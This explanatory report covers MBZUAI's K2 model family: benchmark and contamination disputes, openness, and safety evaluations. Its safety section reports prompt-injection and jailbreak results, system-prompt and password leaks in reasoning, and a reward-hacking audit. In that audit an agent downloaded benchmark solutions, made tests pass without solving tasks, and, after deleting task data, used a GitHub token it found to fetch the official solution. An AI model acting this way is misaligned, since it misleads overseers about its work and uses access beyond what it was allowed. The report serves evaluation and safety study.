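K2 Think's claim to lead in mathematics depends on the "questions equal" column. DeepSeek V3.1 beat K2 Think on three of the four tests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B beat it on two.

K2 Think was weaker outside mathematics. It scored 63.97 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.22. The report's text wrongly gives GPT-OSS 20B's score as 42.20, which is another model's score in the report's table, and so presents a nine-point deficit as a 22-point lead.

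### The ETH Zurich critique

The SRI Lab, a computer science group at ETH Zurich, published its objections as *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). The most serious was data contamination. At least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems and about 130 of the 599 LiveCodeBench samples (22 per cent) used to test K2 Think were also in its training data. A model can remember the answers to problems it has trained on, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that contamination has made reinforcement learning results unreliable more generally.

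K2 Think led GPT-OSS 120B by 0.79 points on 263 questions, or about two questions. The overlap does not show how many answers K2 Think had memorized, but if it solved even three of the 87 problems only because it had trained on them, it would otherwise have scored below GPT-OSS 120B. Some rivals may also have trained on Omni-MATH, since its problems are public, but outsiders cannot check this when developers keep their training data private.

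The lab also objected that K2 Think's scores came from the best of three attempts, while its rivals had one attempt each. The table shows that IFM's model on its own trails Nvidia's Nemotron 32B on all four tests, including AIME 2025, where it scores 77.72 against Nemotron's 82.71. Nemotron is the fairest comparison because it is the same size and also started from Qwen2.5. It is reasonable to test a whole system, since that is what people use, but then the rivals should get a planner and a judge as well. A claim about what 32 billion parameters can do should also count the parameters of the planner and judge.

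The same problem affects IFM's efficiency figures. Cheng and colleagues report that planning shortened the final answers by 2 to 12 per cent. On AIME 2025, K2 Think's answers averaged 24,266 tokens, compared with 19,151 for GPT-OSS 120B. The K2 Think figures count only the answer the judge kept. If the discarded answers were about as long, the system generated about 73,000 tokens per question.

According to the lab, some rival models ran at weaker settings or in older versions. IFM's notes partly confirm this. IFM writes that its DeepSeek R1 scores are from the original release, and that it left out an updated version that performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1. On HMMT, the original R1 scored 47 per cent and V3.1 scored 84 per cent. The results table also lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 at "High" effort but gives no setting for the GPT-OSS models, whose effort is also adjustable.

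The last objection concerns the average. The two AIME contests and HMMT have 30 questions each, so the combined score is

$$\frac{30\,(90.83+81.24+73.75)+173\,(60.73)}{263} \approx 67.99$$

Every question counts equally, so Omni-MATH, with 173 of the 263 questions, makes up about 66 per cent of the score. This weighting is normal, and results on a large test depend less on luck than results on a small one. K2 Think beat every open rival on Omni-MATH, but at least half of that test was in its training data. If each test counts equally instead, K2 Think falls behind both GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1.

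IFM does not appear to have published a direct reply. It posted a revised *K2-Think* (2025) on 15 September with the same scores, the same comparison models and the same misquoted LiveCodeBench figure. In July 2026, the download page still labelled the disputed results "pass@1", a term that normally means one attempt per question.

K2 Think was a good reasoning model for its size, but the critique is correct that the published evidence does not show it matched the best open models in mathematics. It was probably somewhat behind them.

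### K2 Think V2

In January 2026, IFM released K2 Think V2, which it built on its own 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 instead of Qwen. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), IFM changed the Guru dataset by adding science questions from an Nvidia dataset, selecting problems by their difficulty for K2-V2, and removing problems that overlapped with key benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning was short, with about 200 updates using answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more using answers of up to 64,000. IFM also made the model's choice of words more random during training so that its attempts at the same problem would differ more.

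IFM's *K2 Think V2*, the new download page, reports much higher scores in mathematics. V2 reached 90.42 on AIME 2025, up from 81.24, and 84.79 on HMMT, up from 73.75. Science scores barely changed, going from 71.08 to 72.98 on GPQA Diamond and from 9.95 to 9.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. MBZUAI mentions no planner or judge in its account of V2, so these are probably the model's own single answers. If so, the fair comparison on AIME 2025 is with the first model's 77.72, a gain of nearly 13 points.

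Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, also tested K2 Think V2 and scored it four points above K2-V2 on its Intelligence Index, according to MBZUAI. Most of that gain came from two changes: the rate at which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer fell from 89 to 52 per cent, and its score on long documents rose from 33 to 53 per cent. These real improvements don't show how well it does at contest mathematics, for which the scores still come from IFM.

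The V2 work answers most of the ETH Zurich critique for the new model. IFM reports the mathematics tests separately, so no single test can dominate an average, and Artificial Analysis has no obvious reason to run V2's rivals in weak settings. The answer on contamination is incomplete. MBZUAI (2026) called the data "fully decontaminated" in a press release, but neither the release nor the longer account gives the method or the number of problems removed. Even if Guru is clean, K2-V2's pre-training data may have contained test questions. Outsiders can check, because IFM published both datasets.

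### How IFM searched the K2-Horizon data

IFM disclosed more about K2-Horizon. Section 4.8 of *K2-Horizon* describes how IFM searched the training data with a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds runs of eight tokens shared between a document and a benchmark question. The tool extends each match as far as possible and scores the overlap. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and a document scores higher if it contains the answer as well as the question. IFM deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more.

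The search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 85 per cent of the matches were with MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, two large sets of exam questions. IFM found no matches for AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond. The counts exclude another 12,616 matches in the Arabic corpus and a set of worked reasoning examples, because IFM had not finished cleaning those two collections. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any collection were affected.

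Low rates are only partly reassuring, because the tool cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. The sample question about primes is eight words long, so a document that copied it would share a run of eight tokens (counting each word as a token), but one that asked for "the smallest prime greater than 2600" would not. This matters particularly for K2-Horizon, because its synthetic training data includes many rewritten mathematics solutions. If a test problem was in the source material, the search could have missed its rewritten version.

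IFM also removed matches for only 18 of the 208 benchmarks it searched for, mostly older tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs. The 18 do not include Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode or Terminal-Bench, on which IFM compares the finished flagship with its rivals, or the two tests that the SRI Lab found contaminated. *K2-Horizon* does not give the number of matches for the other 190. IFM could publish those counts with little extra work, since it has already run the search.

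### What "sovereign" means

MBZUAI's announcement calls V2 "fully sovereign", meaning that IFM controlled every stage of training, from the first pre-training data to the final reinforcement learning, and did not start from another developer's model. The term also means that the whole process is open to inspection. The first K2 Think met neither condition, because Alibaba made the base model and has not released its training data. MBZUAI wrongly called that system "fully open source" in 2025, then correctly said in 2026 that V2 was the first version to be open from end to end.

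The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026), an outside record of what developers release, lists V2's weights, data and training code as available but describes the datasets' licences as "complicated".

A model can be sovereign in this sense and still depend on foreign companies. MBZUAI says that V2 used only data "curated" by IFM, which could still include science questions from Nvidia. Cerebras, the American chip supplier whose hardware made the first K2 Think fast, announced V2 jointly with IFM and G42. If a foreign developer withdrew its own model, an Emirati institution could keep running and retraining V2, but it would still need chips.

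For K2-Horizon, IFM relied more than before on data from American and Chinese models, from pre-training to the final fine-tuning. IFM keeps that text whatever the models' developers do next, but it would need models of similar quality to produce more.

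## Research on AI safety and trustworthiness

IFM tests whether its models help with harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first test but be useless, so the test sets include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python program.

### Safety in conversation

The first K2 Think model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four areas of safety. The paper *K2-Think* reports that the model scored highest, at 0.89, for staying safe through long conversations and lowest, at 0.56, for cybersecurity and data protection.

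IFM gave K2-V2 a larger test of 14,700 questions, about 200 from each of 72 datasets, and counted 12,702 of the responses, or 86.4 per cent, as desirable. According to *K2-V2*, the model gave safe responses more than 95 per cent of the time for most types of risk, but only 89.8 per cent for privacy. The overall score is lower, probably in part because it also counts needless refusals as failures. K2-V2 scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous.

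More than half of the datasets on which K2-V2 scored below 0.8 consisted of jailbreaks, prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. K2-V2 also tended to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. IFM had not trained it to keep these instructions secret, because IFM publishes its own. IFM acknowledges that the model is less suitable for products whose developers want to hide their instructions.

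K2-V2 writes out its reasoning before answering, and IFM found that the reasoning was sometimes less safe than the answer. In one test, the model had to keep a password from users who didn't already know it, but it sometimes wrote the password in its reasoning. IFM saw similar lapses in several proprietary models. The gap in safety between reasoning and answer varied across datasets, and IFM gives no overall rate. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so they can see a secret written there even if the final answer withholds it.

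For K2 Think V2, MBZUAI reports safety rates above 97 per cent in three of four broad areas. The fourth, which covers privacy, personal data and physical safety, scored 83 per cent, and IFM labelled its risk level "Critical". The model also refused 89.5 per cent of requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). MBZUAI said this version had resolved the earlier problem of over-refusal, but gave no figure for this in its announcement.

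The K2-Horizon tests are the most informative because IFM ran the old and new models on the same questions. Each K2-Horizon model answered 16,458 questions from 88 sets, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. K2-V2 was tested on all but one of the sets. The table gives average scores from *K2-Horizon*, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Area | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
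| All question sets | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless questions | 0.637 | 0.800 |

K2-V2 and K2-Horizon tied overall, but K2-V2 resisted attacks better and K2-Horizon answered many more harmless questions. Which one is safer depends on the use. A public chatbot that faces constant attacks might be safer with the older K2-V2.

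K2-Horizon still refused about half the questions in two hard sets of harmless prompts, and it failed on 24 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. IFM found these weaknesses in models of every size and attributes them to the training recipe, so a better recipe could improve the whole family. Refusal of plainly harmful requests depended somewhat more on size. The flagship scored 0.976 and the 0.9B model scored 0.873.

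IFM also wrote tests about the UAE. One contains harmful requests about subjects such as government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure. K2-Horizon refused 99.5 per cent of them, against 96 per cent for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. IFM suggests that the Chinese models missed some harms that require regional knowledge to recognise. That may be right, but the score alone does not show how the test distinguishes harmful requests from political criticism, which matters when a state-funded university writes the questions. A separate test used leading questions on controversial topics, to which IFM wanted balanced answers. K2-Horizon declined 12 per cent of these, compared with 29.5 per cent for K2-V2, and answered 71 per cent with full neutrality.

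### Safety when the model can act

K2-Horizon did much worse as an agent. IFM gave the flagship and three rivals 311 tasks, 254 harmful and 57 legitimate, in isolated test environments where they could use a browser, run code and change files.

In 194 of the harmful tasks, the user asked directly for something malicious. Another 40 tested prompt injection, in which the user asks for something harmless but a web page, file or tool contains hostile instructions. The other 20 built up to a harmful request over several turns. For most tasks, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the whole record of the agent's actions and rated the harm from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the agent was rated 2 or 3, meaning that it had given usable help towards the harmful goal.

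| Result (per cent of tasks) | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable help after a direct request | 34.0 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 34.5 |
| Usable help after prompt injection | 62.5 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Usable help, all harmful tasks | 41.7 | 28.4 | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

Each model tried each task once, so small differences mean little. Under prompt injection, K2-Horizon did worse than Kimi K3 on a single task. Its gap with GLM-5.2 is larger and comes mostly from tasks involving files and computer control. K2-Horizon fully refused 30 per cent of malicious file tasks, while GLM-5.2 refused 85 per cent.

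IFM calls the underlying problem "shallow safety". K2-Horizon refused 84.3 per cent of direct requests in the general category, where the wording usually made the harm obvious. It refused far less often when the harm lay in the action itself, such as running a malicious program. This suggests the model learned to recognise dangerous words better than dangerous actions. All four models did about equally badly on malicious code.

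Larger models were not reliably safer. The 32B model gave usable help about as rarely as the flagship. But it completed only 66.7 per cent of the legitimate tasks, compared with the flagship's 86 per cent, so it probably seemed safer partly because it was less capable.

Based on these results, IFM considers the three largest models viable as chatbots if developers add safeguards and test them for their own application. For agents, it recommends human approval of consequential actions and tight limits on access to files and code. Although IFM built the models largely for agentic work, it says the results do not support unattended use at any size.

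The scores may underestimate the risks. IFM used fixed prompts, while a real attacker would adapt to the model's responses. IFM also did not test for deception, persuasion or whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The reward-hacking audit

An agent can also misbehave without being asked to, for example through reward hacking, where a model passes a test or earns a reward by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task as intended. IFM looked for reward hacking in the flagship model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test on which the model scored 70.2 per cent.

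The flagship had attempted 89 tasks eight times each and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. IFM gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the full record of each pass along with the reference solution. It flagged 24 passes, or 4.8 per cent, from 10 of the tasks:

- In eight cases, the agent read the expected answer in the task's setup files.
- In five, it copied a fix from the public code of the project behind the task.
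- In five, it used correct results that the task's own files exposed.
- In four, it downloaded the benchmark's solution.
- In two, it made the tests pass without solving the task.

In one case, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then came across an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, found the task's official solution online and wrote "Jackpot!" in its notes. That word appeared in four of the 500 passing records, and the judge flagged all four.

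Counting the flagged passes as failures lowers the flagship's score to 66.9 per cent. That is still above the 65.2 per cent IFM reported for MiniMax M3, but IFM audited only its own model, so the rivals' scores might also fall if audited. The audit covered only successful attempts, so the 4.8 per cent excludes any in which the agent tried to cheat and failed.

### Faculty research

IFM's safety tests build partly on the work of the university's language researchers. Preslav Nakov and Timothy Baldwin helped create Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. The K2-Horizon flagship now scores 1.000 on it, so the set is too easy for comparing strong models.

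Nakov and Baldwin have since worked on safety tests for other languages. With Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, they published *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025), which contains 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world. Some are direct or indirect attacks, and others are harmless but contain sensitive words. They tested five models and found large differences in safety. They also judged the answers from a government's and an opposition's point of view, because the two may disagree about what counts as harmful. IFM's UAE tests would be easier to interpret if IFM also judged answers from both points of view.

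Nakov's group also studies whether people can recognise machine-written text. Earlier studies had often found that people do no better than guessing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Yuxia Wang and colleagues had 19 annotators judge texts from 16 datasets in nine languages. The annotators were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average. The machine texts tended to be less concrete and less varied, and to miss cultural nuances. Explaining these differences to the models in the prompt narrowed the gap in more than half of the cases. The study aimed to find the upper limit of human ability, so an ordinary reader would probably do worse.

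The group has also worked on reducing the cost of automated fact-checking. Many systems run a fixed number of web searches for each claim before judging it. In *FIRE*, Zhuohan Xie and colleagues (2025) had the language model decide after each search whether it had enough evidence. Their system was slightly more accurate than strong alternatives and cut language model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5.

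IFM is applying a similar idea to mathematics with MathErrataBench, which tests whether models can find errors in 200 research papers. The errors are mostly ones that the papers' authors later corrected. Of the 717 errors, 224 are claims that go further than the proof. These are important to catch as models write more mathematics, because a model's argument can read well and still be wrong.

### Eric Xing on AI risk

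Xing does not think AI threatens human survival. In *The RenAIssance*, Xing (2023) compared warnings that it does to a belief that a bicycle will fly if someone keeps making it faster. He argued that getting from chatbots to human extinction would take several separate breakthroughs, most of them probably impossible. He also wrote that the regulation then under discussion was meant to protect large technology companies' profits from open-source competitors.

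Xing's bicycle analogy shows that past progress does not prove what comes next, but not that the next step is impossible. We know why a bicycle can't fly, and Xing names no comparable barrier for AI beyond general limits such as energy. He also gives no evidence for his claim about the motives behind regulation.

MBZUAI's head takes some present harms seriously. In an earlier MBZUAI interview, *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech ‘atomic bomb’*, he warned about opaque systems, citing the influence of social media advertising and disturbing answers from language models.

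Xing made his main argument about catastrophic risk at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026), he said that AI is software and must pass many human checkpoints before it can do physical harm. For example, someone who finds the idea of a nuclear bomb online still needs the materials and a laboratory. Xing also said keeping a model closed does not stop people from misusing it.

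Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, disagreed with Xing on the same panel. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Bengio called today's open models a net benefit, including for safety. But he said that nobody should publish the genetic sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet, and that a future AI system might be able to generate one. He proposed putting such systems under shared international control so that no single government or company could dominate them. Xing replied that making a virus is difficult. He had earlier compared adapting to AI with living alongside a virus, which causes "some casualties" but leaves the population stronger.

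The checkpoint argument is partly convincing for biological and nuclear weapons, which require materials and equipment. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can steal data or disable a system without any physical step. This is a practical concern for K2-Horizon. In its own tests, cyberattack requests were its weakest area of direct harm in conversation, and malicious file and code tasks were among its weakest areas as an agent.

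### What would stop a release

MBZUAI and IFM do not appear to have published a policy on which dangerous capabilities would stop them from releasing a model. Several large developers have such a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment among the usual parts.

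The university's partner G42 is among the companies METR lists. G42 (2025) announced a framework with thresholds for biological and cybersecurity risks, a governance board and independent audits. It sorts models into four security levels and mentions possible open-source release only for the first, which covers models with no significant security risks. The safety section of *K2-Horizon* does not mention this framework.

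The release of K2 Think V2 shows why a written rule would help. IFM labelled one area of risk "Critical" and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the label covered a mixture of privacy and physical safety and came from a score of 83 per cent. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the decision. IFM could start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, which begins with preliminary, low-cost tests.

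### The safety case for and against full openness

In an interview with Goldman (2025), *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase of AI power*, Xing said that open source puts pressure on closed systems and lets more people understand and build with the technology. Openness also helps the UAE build influence and credibility in AI, so his interest in it is not only scientific.

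The strongest safety argument for full openness is that outsiders can investigate a model without trusting its developer, as the ETH Zurich researchers did with K2 Think. Safety researchers could use the same access to trace a harmful behaviour to its source.

IFM compared checkpoints to find out how the K2-Horizon flagship had learned to wait for a slow terminal. At the end of mid-training, the model got stuck in loops of interruptions in 12.9 per cent of its Terminal-Bench attempts. These loops almost disappeared during the final fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning demonstrations, the agent waited in 70.1 per cent of the turns after the terminal showed no change. It waited in none of the 446 such turns in the comparable mid-training data.

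IFM has not released the data from those two stages, so outsiders can't fully repeat this analysis. This especially limits safety research, because developers teach models much of their refusal behaviour in fine-tuning. K2-V2 is therefore the better model for such studies.

One argument against full openness is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model for everyone, and it can also watch for misuse and block accounts. If IFM publishes a corrected version of an open model, people can keep using the old one. They can also remove the model's refusals, because a fairly small amount of further training can undo its safety training. Publishing every stage makes this even easier, since the release includes checkpoints from before the final fine-tuning.

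The chat tests in *K2-Horizon* assume an attacker who types into an ordinary chat window and cannot alter the model. They are useful to a company deciding whether to offer K2-Horizon to its customers, but IFM's tests do not cover a determined attacker who downloads the weights and changes them. To assess that risk, IFM would need to directly measure the model's dangerous capabilities when it refuses nothing, including the biological and chemical capabilities that IFM left out.

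The case for releasing the current K2 models is probably stronger than the case for withholding them. GLM-5.2, whose weights are already public, outperforms the K2-Horizon flagship on many tests. Withholding K2-Horizon would therefore have done little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, and researchers would have lost an unusually well-documented model. This argument depends on IFM staying behind other open developers, but IFM says it aims to catch up with them.
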